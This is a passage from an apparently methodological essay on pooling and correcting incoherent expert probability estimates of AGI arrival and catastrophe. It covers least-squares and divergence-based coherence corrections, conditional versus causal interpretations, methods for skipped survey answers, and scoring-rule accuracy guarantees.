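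A different objection, from Pettigrew (2022), is that CAP gives people extra influence for stating probabilities that their other answers already imply. Suppose two people assess three exclusive outcomes, one of which must happen. The first gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The second gives the first two outcomes 0.2 and 0.6 and skips the third, whose probability must then be 0.2. CAP gives the third outcome 0.425. If the second person writes down the 0.2, CAP gives that outcome 0.35, although nobody's opinion has changed. Pettigrew proves that no smooth measure of distance avoids this problem. Doubling the weight of the first person's answer for the third outcome, when the second person skips it, doesn't help either, since CAP then gives that outcome 0.45 rather than 0.35.

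A better solution is to fill in the answers that people's other answers determine. Hess and Levine do this for coherent experts. They also divide each expert's total disagreement with the panel by the number of events counted, so that nobody gains influence by answering more questions.

In the example panel, adding R1's implied P(D) of 0.27 to the three stated values nearly doubles the average, from 0.057 to 0.11. Filling in doesn't work for R3, who gave too few answers, or for R4, whose answers contradict each other.

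## What changes when some of the answers are conditional probabilities?

R4's answers break the rule that P(D) equals P(A) × P(D|A). CAP can still search for the nearest coherent answers, but this rule multiplies two unknowns, while the rules for plain events only add and subtract them. The coherent answers therefore no longer form a convex set, and CAP loses some of the properties that depended on convexity.

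If R1 answers 0.27 for P(D), as R1's other answers imply, then R1 and R2 are both coherent and have answered every question. Their average answers are 0.70 for P(A), 0.20 for P(D|A) and 0.16 for P(D). But 0.70 × 0.20 is 0.14, so the averages are incoherent. The 0.02 difference is the covariance that also makes it wrong to multiply average answers. When coherent people answer the same questions about plain events, CAP doesn't change their averages. Here it would lower the average P(D) from 0.16 to 0.147, although neither respondent made a mistake.

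Osherson and Vardi's stock-market data did not raise this problem because, as Predd and colleagues describe them, the forecasts covered single events and combinations such as "*p* and *q*" or "*p* or *q*", but no conditional probabilities. An AI risk survey could also avoid conditional probabilities by asking for the probability that AGI arrives *and* causes a catastrophe. For the example panel, however, that probability is P(D), and an analyst who used only such answers would have to discard R3.

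### Correcting R4 by least squares

Write *a* for P(A) and *c* for P(D|A), so that P(D) is *ac*. CAP then minimises

(a − 0.80)² + (c − 0.05)² + (ac − 0.10)²

Setting the two derivatives to zero and rearranging gives

a = (0.80 + 0.10c) / (1 + c²)

c = (0.05 + 0.10a) / (1 + a²)

Each equation uses the other's result, so one can start with R4's own P(A) and alternate between the two. With *a* at 0.80, the second equation gives 0.0793 for *c*. The first then gives 0.8029 for *a*, and another round changes almost nothing. R4's corrected answers are 0.803 for P(A), 0.079 for P(D|A) and 0.064 for P(D).

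P(A) hardly changes because changing it has little effect on the product. Raising P(A) by one percentage point raises the product by only 0.08 points, while raising P(D|A) by one point raises it by 0.8. When the risk is small, least squares therefore leaves the timeline almost unchanged, even if the timeline is the respondent's least reliable answer.

The correction can also make R4 less accurate. If AGI arrives and causes no catastrophe, the true values are 1, 0 and 0, and the correction lowers R4's total squared error from 0.053 to 0.049. If AGI causes a catastrophe, all three true values are 1, and the error rises from 1.753 to 1.764. The increase is small, but convexity would rule it out if all three answers were unconditional probabilities.

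### Fitting the whole panel at once

The same method works for all five respondents. Three of them answered P(A), with a mean of 0.733. Four answered P(D|A), with a mean of 0.1625, and three answered P(D), with a mean of 0.0567. A blank adds nothing to the sum, which is harmless only if people's reasons for skipping a question have nothing to do with the answer. Apart from a constant that reflects how much people disagree, the sum of squares is

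3(a − 0.733)² + 4(c − 0.1625)² + 3(ac − 0.0567)²

and the equations to solve are

a = (0.733 + 0.0567c) / (1 + c²)

c = (0.65 + 0.17a) / (4 + 3a²)

The solution is 0.727 for P(A), 0.138 for P(D|A) and 0.101 for P(D). The value for P(D) is a compromise between the average stated P(D), 0.057, and the product of the average stated P(A) and P(D|A), 0.119.

This fit uses every answer, but it treats the panel as one person who answered some questions several times. It therefore ignores that R1, who is the most confident of AGI, is also the most worried about it. Correcting R4 first and then averaging the P(D) of R1, R2 and R4 keeps that connection and gives 12.8%, but it leaves out R3 and R5. Correcting each person's answers first seems better when most people have answered at least two questions, while the joint fit is more useful when many have given only one number.

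### Searches that stop at the wrong answer

Without convexity, the sum of squares can have more than one local minimum. Suppose one respondent gives 0.90 for P(A) and 0.80 for P(D|A), while 20 others answer only P(D), all with 0.02. The first respondent's answers imply a P(D) of 0.72, so no coherent set of estimates can match every answer. In the best fit, AGI is likely and fairly safe, with P(A) at 0.83 and P(D|A) at 0.08. At a second local minimum, AGI is unlikely and very dangerous, with P(A) at 0.12 and P(D|A) at 0.66.

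The sum of squares is 0.57 at the first point and 0.70 at the second. A program that improves its answer in small steps will stop at the second point if it starts nearby, because every small change from there makes the fit worse. Running the program from several starting points usually reveals the problem, and an analyst can check a grid of values when there are only two unknowns.

The example panel does not have this problem. Its sum of squares has only one low point, which is always true when P(D) has no more answers than either of the other two questions. The problem can arise in surveys where a large group gives only overall risks and a few people give the parts.

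### Weighting a conditional answer by the chance of AGI

Plain least squares treats an error in P(D|A) as equally serious whether AGI is nearly certain or very unlikely. Betting suggests a different rule. The parties call off a conditional bet if the condition fails, so an error in P(D|A) can cost money only if AGI arrives. If the true conditional risk is *c* and someone states *p*, the expected cost under squared-error scoring is

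P(A) × (c − p)²

Using this penalty for the conditional answers changes R4's corrected P(D) from 0.064 to 0.067, and the panel's from 0.101 to 0.096.

The weighting also restores convexity if the analyst describes each candidate solution by P(A) and P(D). Jones explains the geometry in terms of joint distributions. R4's conditional answer of 0.05 requires P(D) − 0.05 × P(A) = 0. This equation is linear, so the distributions that satisfy it form a flat set. For a conditional answer p, the weighted penalty is (P(D) − p × P(A))² / P(A), which is convex, so a search can no longer stop at a false solution.

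The fit can now reduce the penalty by lowering P(A). For the panel of 21 in the previous example, weighting gives a single solution, with a P(D|A) of 0.09, but P(A) falls from the stated 0.90 to 0.58. Plain least squares lowered it only to 0.83. Disagreement about how dangerous AGI would be is enough to lower P(A), though it is no reason to think AGI less likely. If nobody in the example panel had answered P(D), the weighted fit would still lower P(A) from 0.733 to 0.727.

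Jones finds an extreme version of the problem in a method based on KL divergence. If all the answers are conditional on the same event and they conflict, the best fit gives that event a probability of zero. For example, a fit to only the panel's four answers for P(D|A) would give AGI a zero probability of ever arriving. Jones's remedy is to set a small minimum for the event's probability, and a proof shows that the conditional estimates then match those from a fit that considers only futures in which the event happens. This works for a panel that answered only conditional questions, but it helps little if the members also estimated P(A), because the fit can still lower their estimate far before it reaches the minimum.

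An analyst could instead fix the weight in advance, say at 0.73. This removes the incentive to lower P(A), but a single solution is no longer guaranteed.

### A divergence for conditional answers

Capotorti, Regoli and Vattari (2009), in *On the use of a new discrepancy measure to correct incoherent assessments*, apply the same weighting to binary KL divergence. They multiply each answer's divergence by the probability of its condition, so an unconditional answer has a weight of 1. The measure comes from a logarithmic score that ignores any conditional forecast whose condition fails. If the new answers are right, the measure equals the expected improvement in that score from replacing the stated answers with them. Capotorti, Regoli and Vattari (2010), in *Correction of incoherent conditional probability assessments*, study the measure's formal properties, including that the sum is convex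 in the joint distribution, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. The nearest coherent answers are also unique as long as every condition ends up with a positive probability.

For R4, the method multiplies the odds of D given A by 1.63 and divides the odds of D by the same number. This gives P(A) = 0.805, P(D|A) = 0.079 and P(D) = 0.064, almost the same as with least squares. For the whole panel, however, P(D) is 0.074, compared with 0.101 under least squares, mainly because R5's 0.02 has much more influence on a logarithmic scale.

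The method also accepts ranges, which could help experts who would rather say "5% to 15%" than 10%. In one example, a source puts the probability of C given A between 0.1 and 0.3, the probability of C given B between 0.2 and 0.4, and the probability of C given "A or B" between 0.6 and 0.8. The first two ranges allow the third probability to be anything from 0.07 to 0.52, so even the low end of the source's range, 0.6, is too high. The correction widens the first two ranges and lowers the third to between 0.49 and 0.65. When coherent experts give ranges for the same questions, the method returns a range wide enough to contain them all, which may not be much help to someone who wants a single figure.

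Answers of exactly 0 or 1 need separate treatment because the score is undefined there. Capotorti and colleagues hold these answers fixed where they can, because someone who gives an extreme answer may not want to compromise on it. The same rule would apply to an expert who carelessly typed 100% for P(A).

In *Coherent correction of inconsistent conditional probability assessments*, Capotorti and Regoli (2008) look for a solution that stays close to the answers without adding information nobody supplied, which matters when the answers leave parts of the joint distribution undetermined. In *A further step for efficient corrections of inconsistent probabilistic data sets*, Baioletti and Capotorti (2023) offer a method for large sets of conditional answers. Its memory use grows much more slowly than that of methods that list every possible outcome.

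### Treating the answers as noisy readings

Leonard Savage complained in 1954 that probability theory shows people when their opinions conflict, but not which opinion to give up. He wrote that we give up the ones we feel less sure of, and that the theory has no way to represent that feeling. *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) responds by treating a person as a measuring instrument. A surveyor's angles and distances never quite fit the laws of geometry, so the surveyor looks for the true positions that best explain the readings. Similarly, R4 may have coherent beliefs but report them with some error.

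If the errors are independent, equally large on average and follow a bell curve, and the analyst starts with no opinion about R4's beliefs, Bayes' rule gives approximately the same answer as least squares. Predd and colleagues point out that CAP is therefore a special case of this approach. The match is only approximate here, partly because the rule connecting the answers is a product.

Lindley and colleagues give a shortcut for cases where one event requires another, such as dying of cancer and developing it. R4 has in effect estimated P(D) twice, directly as 0.10 and indirectly as 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04. If each stated answer has error variance σ², the indirect estimate has a variance of about (0.80² + 0.05²)σ², or 0.64σ². It is the more precise of the two, since multiplying by a number below one shrinks an error. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives

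0.10 + (0.04 − 0.10) / (1 + 0.80² + 0.05²) = 0.063

In theory, this combined estimate has about 2.6 times the precision (the inverse of the variance) of R4's direct answer. That is probably too optimistic, because someone in a gloomy mood will be gloomy in every answer. In an example about an energy crisis, Lindley and colleagues find that combining a direct and an indirect estimate triples the precision if the errors are independent, but raises it by only half if the errors have correlations of 0.5. The combined probability is 0.67 in both cases. So ignoring correlations between errors may do little harm to the estimate while making it look far more certain than it is.

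The model also helps to judge whether noise plausibly explains the six-point gap between R4's two estimates of P(D). If R4's answers are typically off by one point, the gap is more than four standard deviations from zero, and R4 probably misread a question. If they are typically off by five points, noise could easily produce a gap of this size.

Savage's "sure" and "unsure" opinions are represented by small and large error variances. Lindley and colleagues asked one person for a range around each probability and used the widths of the ranges to set the weights. Suppose R4 gives standard errors of 10 points for P(A), one point for P(D|A) and five points for P(D). The indirect estimate then gets nearly all the weight, and P(D) is 0.042 instead of 0.063. A survey could collect such ranges with one extra question per answer, and they seem a better basis for weights than the analyst's guess.

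We can't tell from any of this whether R4's beliefs are accurate. Lindley and colleagues also describe a second approach, in which an analyst treats the stated probabilities as evidence about the world. A forecaster who says 0.6 before every rainy day and 0.4 before every dry one is badly calibrated, but an analyst who knows this can be sure of rain on hearing 0.6. To use this approach, the analyst needs an opinion about how the expert's answers relate to what happens. An analyst can base that opinion on past records for weather, but no expert has a track record of forecasting AGI catastrophes.

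Lindley and colleagues concede that one could often just ask people to resolve their own contradictions, which would be the obvious first step for R4.

### Small risks and log-odds

The methods differ most in how they treat small probabilities. The table compares each method's penalty for changing an answer from 2% to 3% with its penalty for changing one from 50% to 51%. For methods that weight conditional answers, the comparison holds P(A) fixed. The method in the last row uses squared distance between log-odds, which Lindley and colleagues suggest may suit small probabilities better.

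| Method | Relative cost of one point at 2% | R4's P(D) | Panel's P(A) | Panel's P(D\|A) | Panel's P(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 1 | 0.064 | 0.727 | 0.138 | 0.101 |
| Squared distance, conditionals weighted by P(A) | 1 | 0.067 | 0.721 | 0.133 | 0.096 |
| Binary KL, conditionals weighted by P(A) | 11 | 0.064 | 0.748 | 0.099 | 0.074 |
| Squared distance in log-odds | 108 | 0.064 | 0.743 | 0.100 | 0.074 |

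The choice barely matters for R4 but changes the panel's risk by about a quarter. Lindley and colleagues argue for log-odds because people's errors are smaller in absolute terms near 0 and 1 than in the middle. This is plausible, since an expert who says 2% might easily have said 3%, but probably not 12%, whereas someone who says 50% might well have said 60%. Log-odds also prevent a correction from pushing a small risk down to zero.

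The disadvantage of the log-odds fit is that one very low answer can dominate the result. If R5 had said 0.02% instead of 2%, the log-odds fit would fall from 7.4% to 3.8%, while the least-squares fit would fall only from 10.1% to 9.9%. Few people can tell a risk of 0.02% from one of 0.2%, so it is worrying that a panel's estimate can depend so heavily on the difference.

It also matters whether the conflict is within one person's answers or between several people's. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who give a proposition probabilities of 1% and 10%, when you have no idea which to trust. As with the earlier bet on two coins, the average probability, 5.5%, is a better guide to action than the 3.2% from averaging log-odds. A sensible compromise is to use log-odds to correct each person's contradictions, because the aim there is to undo a reporting error, and then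 to average probabilities across people. For R1, R2 and R4 this gives 12.8%, the same result as correcting R4 by least squares.

### What "if AGI is built" means

All these methods assume that respondents understood the condition as the product rule requires. P(D|A) is the probability of catastrophe after *learning* that AGI has arrived, taking into account whatever else that news would suggest about the world. But someone asked about the risk "if AGI is built" may instead imagine adding AGI to the world as it is. This is a causal supposition, and the probability of catastrophe under it can differ from P(D|A).

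Suppose a respondent thinks the world is equally likely to be careful or reckless about AI. In a careful world, AGI has a 20% chance of arriving and, if it arrives, a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. In a reckless world, the figures are 80% and 30%. Overall, the probability that AGI arrives, P(A), is 50%, and the probability that it arrives and causes a catastrophe, P(D), is 12.5%. If AGI arrives, the world is probably reckless, so P(D|A) is 25%. But if the respondent imagines AGI being built without treating its arrival as evidence about which world they are in, the two worlds remain equally likely and the risk is 17.5%.

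Someone who reports 0.50, 0.175 and 0.125 has made no mistake, yet looks incoherent because 0.50 × 0.175 is 0.0875, not 0.125. Least squares would change their P(D) from 0.125 to 0.096. The objection is therefore serious. If people answered the causal question, their answers shouldn't be put into the equation, and moving those answers to the nearest coherent point makes good answers worse.

There is also no agreed theory of such suppositions that would let an analyst convert one kind of answer into the other. Hajek (2014) criticises two accounts of statements like "if AGI were built, it would cause a catastrophe". Dorothy Edgington holds that they have probabilities but are neither true nor false, while Hannes Leitgeb holds that such a statement is true roughly when the corresponding conditional chance is high enough.

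Some answers are contradictory even under the causal reading. Imagining that AGI is built changes nothing in futures where it arrives anyway, so a causal answer must include all of P(D). It can exceed P(D) only through futures in which AGI would not otherwise have arrived, and those have a total probability of 1 − P(A). A causal answer must therefore lie between P(D) and P(D) + 1 − P(A). The respondent above passes this test, because 0.175 is between 0.125 and 0.625, but R4 fails it, because 0.05 is below the lower bound of 0.10. R4's answers therefore contradict each other on either reading. An analyst who doesn't know how respondents understood the condition could use this looser test before correcting anyone's answers.

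The two readings give the same answer if whatever makes AGI more likely doesn't affect how dangerous it would be. That seems doubtful, because competition between companies could both bring AGI sooner and leave less time for safety.

Better wording can remove much of the ambiguity. A survey could say, "Suppose you learn in 2100 that AGI has arrived. Taking into account what this tells you about the world, how likely is it that AGI has caused a catastrophe?" It could also ask people to picture 100 possible futures, say how many include the arrival of AGI, and then say how many of those include a catastrophe. Counting futures leaves little room for the causal reading. Giving one of these wordings to a random half of the respondents and the usual "if AGI is built" to the other half would show how much the wording matters.

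The causal question is still worth asking, because a government deciding whether to permit AGI wants to know what its decision would cause. If AGI tends to arrive in reckless worlds, that shouldn't count against building it in a careful one. But researchers who want the causal answer should ask for it separately, and analysts should not multiply it by P(A).

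## What should be done about respondents who skip questions?

R3 gave a conditional risk but no probability of AGI, and R5 gave only an overall risk. R1 also left P(D) blank, but R1's other answers determine it. If the panel's risk is the average of its members' values of P(D), with R4's corrected to 0.064, only R3's value is unknown. The average could be anywhere from 8.1% to 12.1%, depending on the probability R3 would have given for AGI. To choose a figure within that range, an analyst needs some idea of why R3 skipped the question.

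### Three kinds of blank

Statisticians sort missing answers into three kinds, following a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. Suppose 100 people take a survey that asks for the probability of AGI by 2100.

In the first case, the blanks are unrelated to respondents' views, as when survey software hides the timeline question from 30 people at random. Statisticians call these answers "missing completely at random". Their absence doesn't bias the average, and the same is true of the deliberate blanks in the AI Impacts survey.

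In the second case, which is confusingly called "missing at random", people's other answers explain the blanks. Say that 50 of 100 respondents are worried about AI and would put P(A) at 0.90 on average, while the other 50 would put it at 0.50. The true average is 0.70. If half of the worried people skip the timeline question and everyone else answers it, the average falls to 0.63. An analyst can correct this because the answers for P(D|A) show who is worried. Counting each of the 25 worried answers twice brings the average back to 0.70. This correction works only if the worried people who skipped have the same timelines, on average, as the worried people who answered.

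In the third case, whether people skip a question depends on the answer they would have given. If people who think AGI is all but impossible find the timeline question silly and skip it, the average will be too high, as it is when an analyst drops people who say "never". Reweighting won't help, since their other answers may look like everyone else's.

An analyst can often rule out the first case by comparing the other answers of people who skipped the timeline question with those of people who answered it. But the analyst can't distinguish the second case from the third using the recorded answers alone, because those two cases differ only in the missing answers.

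### The methods on the example panel

| Method | Panel's P(D) |
|---|---|
| Drop R3 and R5 as incomplete | 12.8% |
| Average the four known values of P(D) | 10.1% |
| Fit all the answers at once by least squares | 10.1% |
| Give R3 the others' average P(A) | 11.0% |
| Predict R3's P(A) from R3's P(D\|A) | 11.2% |
| Worst-case bounds | 8.1% to 12.1% |

Dropping incomplete respondents gives a figure outside the worst-case bounds, so no answer from R3 could have produced it. This happens because dropping them also removes R5, who skipped the questions about the parts but gave the panel's lowest estimate of the overall risk.

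This method also wastes a lot of data. If people have an independent 90% chance of answering each of ten questions, only 35% of them answer all ten. Forecasting tournaments have far more gaps. In the tournament analysed in *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014), the median forecaster took part in 36 of 166 questions. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) kept only the hundred most active forecasters in its tournament data, and about 42% of the values in a table of 60 events were still missing.

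Averaging the four known values of P(D) keeps R5 but leaves out R3's 0.20. This assumes that R3's P(D) equals the others' average of 0.101, which would put R3's P(A) at about one half.

The full-panel fit from the previous section also gives 10.1%, but this is a coincidence. The fit leaves each blank out of the sum of squares, which has the same effect as filling it with the panel's fitted value. That may be reasonable for R3, whose P(A) becomes 0.727. But R1's P(D) becomes 0.101, although R1's other answers imply 0.27. R5 gets a P(A) of 0.727 and a P(D|A) of 0.138, whose product is five times the risk R5 stated. The fit therefore assumes that whether a person skips a question is unrelated to the answer they would have given, and that their other answers don't help predict it. Entering 0.27 for R1's P(D) before running the fit raises the result to 11.6%.

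### Filling in the blank

Single imputation replaces a blank with one plausible value. Filling R3's blank with 0.73, the average P(A) of R1, R2 and R4, gives a P(D) of 14.7% for R3 and 11.0% for the panel. This method uses all of R3's answers, and it is reasonable if R3's blank is of the first kind.

For the second kind, the filled-in value should depend on the person's other answers. R1 is both the most worried member and the most confident that AGI will arrive. A straight line fitted to the three complete respondents predicts a P(A) of 0.78 for someone with R3's conditional risk, and using that value for R3 raises the panel's P(D) to 11.2%. Three points are far too few for a reliable line, but the method makes sense for a survey of several hundred people.

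When a survey returns to the same people, their earlier answers can help fill in the ones they skip. Bürgi (2023), in *How to Deal With Missing Observations in Surveys of Professional Forecasters*, deleted a tenth of the forecasts from a survey of US economic forecasters, filled the gaps in several ways, and compared the results with the deleted forecasts. For GDP growth in the current quarter, reusing a person's previous forecast gave a typical error of 0.35 points, while using the average forecast gave 0.22. The best method, with an error of 0.20, started from the average and added part of the person's previous distance from it.

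To apply that method to R3, suppose that R3 had put P(A) at 0.60 in an earlier round, when the average was 0.70, and that people typically keep 80% of their distance from the average. R3's new P(A) would be 0.73 − 0.08 = 0.65, and the panel's P(D) would be 10.7%.

There are two reasons not to expect too much from this. The choice of method made little difference to the accuracy of the combined forecasts, although Bürgi had only ten quarters on which to test that. Also, neither simulation tested how well imputation handles the third kind of gap. One deleted forecasts at random, which produced gaps of the first kind. The other kept the survey's real pattern of gaps but shuffled the forecasts, which also broke any link between skipping and the missing answer.

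Single imputation also treats a guess as an answer. Multiple imputation, which Rubin also proposed, fills the blank several times with different plausible values and includes the variation between the results as extra uncertainty. Giving R3 the P(A) of R1, R2 and R4 in turn makes the panel's P(D) 11.7%, 10.1% and 11.3%. The average is still 11.0%. If the panel were a random sample of experts, the standard error of its mean would be 4.5 points with single imputation and 4.7 with multiple imputation. The difference is small because the panel has only one important blank and its members already disagree widely. It would matter more in a survey where half the timelines were missing.

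### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski has argued since around 1990 that analysts should first work out what the data show without any assumption about the missing answers. For R3's P(D), the extremes are 0 and 0.20, and putting each into the average gives the range from 8.1% to 12.1%. In general,

width of the bounds = share of answers missing × range each missing answer could cover

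which here is 1/5 × 0.20, or four percentage points. Had R3 answered nothing at all, the width would have been 20 points, so R3's conditional answer is useful even without a timeline.

The panel's other two figures have wider bounds because R5's views on them are also missing. R5's P(A) could be anything from 0.02 to 1, so the panel's average P(A) is between 44% and 84%, and the conditional risk in its linear pool is between 12.6% and 18.7%. An analyst can't get the range for the conditional risk by dividing the bounds on P(D) by the bounds on P(A), because the same missing answers affect both probabilities.

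In large surveys, the bounds can be wide compared with the risk itself. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question in the AI Impacts survey answered it. If their mean answer to a question were 9%, the mean for everyone who saw it would be between 8.6% and 12.6%. Counting the 85% of invited researchers who never took part as blanks would widen the bounds to between 1% and 86%, too wide to be useful. Missing answers affect medians less, because one extreme answer can't move a median far. The median P(D) of the example panel is between 5.0% and 6.4%, whatever answer R3 would have given about timelines. The pessimistic case that AI Impacts tested for its extinction questions was a one-sided bound of this type.

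The bounds are often considered too wide to use. *Nonresponse and Focal Point Answers to Subjective Probability Questions* (Kleinjans and van Soest, 2010) describes a study in which Manski and Francesca Molinari applied similar reasoning to rounded answers about people's chances of survival. With minimal assumptions about the rounding, the intervals were wide and uninformative.

A weak assumption can narrow the bounds. If R3's P(A) is no lower than R2's and no higher than R1's, the panel's P(D) is between 10.1% and 11.7%. Readers who reject that assumption can see exactly how much it narrows the bounds. An analyst can also easily check how extreme the missing answer would have to be to change a decision. If a government would act on a risk above 10%, its decision depends on whether R3's P(A) is above 0.48.

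### What a blank can mean

Leaving a question blank can express ignorance better than answering with a probability of 0.5. Predd and colleagues imagine a market analyst who won't forecast the technology sector but will discuss how the NASDAQ stock index moves with currency exchanges. Similarly, R3 may have a view on how dangerous AGI would be but none on when it will arrive.

This is a good reason to let R3 leave the question blank. The analyst still has to decide how to handle the blank, because the panel's P(D) depends on a timeline for R3. If R3 feels ignorant and thinks the others know more, R3 would presumably defer to them, so the imputed value of 11.0% is a fair reading of the blank.

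CAP gives people extra influence for writing down probabilities that their other answers already imply. In *Aggregating abstaining experts* (2017), Pettigrew instead replaces each person's answers with the set of all coherent distributions that fit them. The method then looks for the distribution with the smallest total distance from everyone's sets, where the distance to a set is the average of the distances to its nearest and farthest members. If someone's answers determine everything else, their set has one member, and it no longer matters whether they wrote the implied answers down.

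For someone who leaves real gaps, the method applied to that person alone picks the middle of the range. Pettigrew's example is Cleo, who gives the first of three exclusive outcomes 0.5 and skips the others, which then get 0.25 each. (Pettigrew conjectures that filling in the middle and then averaging always matches the full method. It doesn't match even in the post's own example, where Cleo is pooled with someone who gives 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Filling in and averaging gives the second outcome 0.425, but the distribution with the smallest total distance gives it 0.383.)

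Using the middle of R3's range, a P(A) of 0.50 and a P(D) of 0.10, makes the panel's risk 10.1%. But this fills in R3's blank with the "fifty-fifty" answer that abstaining was meant to avoid.

A blank from a sceptic means something different, because someone who thinks AGI is nearly impossible has little reason to think hard about what would happen if it arrived. Suppose a sixth respondent puts P(A) at 0.01 and skips P(D|A). Their P(D) is at most 0.01, so the blank hardly affects the panel's overall risk. It also hardly affects the conditional risk in a linear pool, which weights each conditional answer by the respondent's P(A). Adding the sceptic to R1, R2 and R4 changes their pooled conditional risk from 17.4% to between 17.3% and 17.8%, depending on the missing answer.

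A plain average of the four conditional answers could be anywhere from 12% to 37%, depending on the sceptic's answer, which the sceptic considers irrelevant. A logarithmic pool has the same weakness because it gives that answer as much weight as anyone else's. I think this is a strong practical argument for the linear pool when a survey includes people who doubt that AGI is possible.

R3's case is different if R3 left the timeline blank because they were unsure. R3's conditional risk is 0.20, so every ten percentage points of P(A) add two percentage points to R3's P(D). There is no reason to expect an unsure person's P(A) to be low, and treating R3 like the sceptic would understate the panel's risk.

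Some blanks mean very little. In the survey behind *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), participants could move on to the next page after answering only one part of a multi-part question, and some did.

### Who skips probability questions?

The best evidence comes from economic forecasting, where the same experts receive the same questions for years. López-Pérez (2016), in *Does uncertainty affect non-response to the European Central Bank's survey*, finds that fewer forecasters reply when the economy is more uncertain, and that those who feel more uncertain seem less likely to reply. The forecasters who remain therefore look more confident than the whole group would. If AI experts behave the same way, the published timelines are too narrow, though this doesn't show whether they are too early or too late.

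*Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) studies a survey of inflation forecasters and also concludes that participation doesn't look random. Many of the forecasters stop responding for long stretches rather than missing a single round, so there is no recent answer to fill the gap with.

Skipping may also be a sign of lower skill. *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* (Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, 2017) finds that good forecasters tend to answer more questions than bad ones, and that the choice of questions helps to identify who is good. That would be a reason to give R3 and R5 less weight. But the pattern could depend on the rules of the contest. According to a comment in *Superforecasters learning to choose easier questions*, participants who skip a question receive the score of the superforecasters' median forecast, so they do better by concentrating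 on questions where they know more than the others. Under that rule, skipping is a sensible way to defer to the group.

Kleinjans and van Soest looked at four probability questions put to members of the American public aged 50 and over, such as the chance of leaving a bequest. About 1% to 4% of people refused to answer or said they didn't know, and this tendency varied with social characteristics, including race and ethnicity. Others may have answered 50% because it can feel more acceptable than admitting they didn't know. In the researchers' model, most answers of 50% came from rounding for three of the questions, but not for the one about future health problems that limit work.

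R2 may have entered 0.50 for P(A) instead of leaving the question blank. But R2's P(D) of 0.05 is exactly half of R2's conditional risk, which suggests that R2 meant the 0.50 or at least used it to work out P(D).

Non-random missing answers don't always distort results much. In a thesis on a German business survey, Seiler finds that the survey's index is very stable under any kind of non-random missing data. That is reassuring for an index used to follow the business cycle, since a constant bias may not hide the ups and downs, but a constant bias in an estimate of catastrophic risk would make the estimate itself wrong.

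### What to report

Readers need the number of answers to each question and the number of people who answered each combination of questions. In the example panel, only R2 and R4 answered all three. A report should also include how many blanks resulted from the survey's design and how many answers the analyst calculated from other answers, such as R1's 0.27.

The estimate should come with its bounds and with results under at least two assumptions about the skipped answers. For this panel, the bounds are 8.1% to 12.1%. If R3 shares the others' average timeline, the risk is 11.0%. If R3 is a sceptic who gives AGI a 10% chance, it is 8.5%. A reader who knows something about R3 can then choose between these two results.

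It is easier to find out why people skip questions while they are taking the survey than afterward. In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, which concerns two flame retardants, the experts complained that they could choose "very low confidence" but not "I don't know" or "out of my expertise". They considered the distinction very important. An AI survey could offer both options and a third for people who think AGI is too unlikely for the question to matter.

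A survey could also follow up each skipped question with an easier one. R3 might be unwilling to give a probability for AGI by 2100 but willing to say whether it is more likely than not. A yes would narrow the panel's bounds to 10.1–12.1%, and a no to 8.1–10.1%.

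## Does correcting incoherence make forecasts more accurate?

Correcting incoherence can make forecasts of plain yes-or-no events more accurate. A theorem guarantees that for any incoherent set of these forecasts, there is a coherent set that scores better whatever happens. The theorem doesn't specify the size of the improvement, which has often been modest in experiments. Averaging several people's answers usually helps about as much. A third method, giving more weight to people whose answers are more coherent, has worked well on some tasks and not at all on others.

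### The guarantee

A scoring rule gives a forecast a penalty once the outcome is known. The Brier score, the best-known rule, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This rule is proper, meaning that people minimize their expected penalty by stating what they believe. In an example from *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007), someone who thinks an event is 60% likely expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying so and 0.2425 for saying 65%. Under absolute error, which doesn't square the difference, saying 65% would lower the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47, so that rule is not proper.

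According to the theorem, if a set of forecasts is incoherent, some coherent set has a lower total penalty in every possible outcome. If a set is coherent, no other set does at least as well in every outcome. De Finetti proved this for squared penalties. In 1982 Lindley extended it to many other rules, but his version applies to the coherence of transformed forecasts instead of the forecasts themselves. The 2007 paper covers every continuous proper rule and applies to the forecasts directly.

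The proof for squared error is short. Let *f* be the stated forecasts, *g* the nearest coherent ones, and *v* the outcome, written as a list of ones and zeros. The total penalty is the squared distance from *f* to *v*, which expands to

|f − v|² = |f − g|² + |g − v|² + 2(f − g)·(g − v)

The last term can't be negative. If it were, the directions from *g* to *f* and from *g* to *v* would form an angle of less than 90 degrees, and a small step from *g* toward *v* would reach a point closer to *f*. That point would also be coherent, because the coherent set is convex and contains both *g* and *v*. But *g* is the coherent point nearest to *f*, so this is impossible. Replacing *f* with *g* therefore lowers the penalty by at least |f − g|², the squared distance between them.

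The theorem applies to Chris, the judge who gave probabilities of 0.95 for *p*, 0 for *q* and 0.60 for *p* and *q* together. CAP changes the last two to 0.30 each, so the squared distance between the original and corrected answers is 0.18.

| What happens | Chris's penalty | After correction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both *p* and *q* | 1.163 | 0.983 | 0.18 |
| Only *p* | 0.363 | 0.183 | 0.18 |
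| Only *q* | 2.263 | 1.483 | 0.78 |
| Neither | 1.263 | 1.083 | 0.18 |

### What the theorem leaves open

The gain in accuracy can be tiny. Someone who gives an event and its opposite 51% each lowers their penalty by only 0.0002 by moving both to 50%. Coherent forecasts can also be much less accurate than incoherent ones. If an event doesn't happen, a coherent forecaster who gave it 99% and its opposite 1% has a penalty of 1.96, while an incoherent forecaster who gave them 50% and 60% has a penalty of 0.41.

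The guarantee also covers only the total. If *q* doesn't happen, Chris's original answer of 0 was perfect and the corrected 0.30 is worse, but the correction improves the answer about both events by more than it worsens this one.

A correction that never worsens a forecast's score under one scoring rule may greatly worsen it under another. In an earlier example, CAP cut a respondent's 5% probability of an AGI catastrophe to zero. This lowers the respondent's total Brier penalty even if the catastrophe happens. But under a logarithmic rule, where the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the penalty for that outcome rises from 3.0 to infinity. Some other coherent forecast would score better than the respondent's under the logarithmic rule, but CAP doesn't find it.

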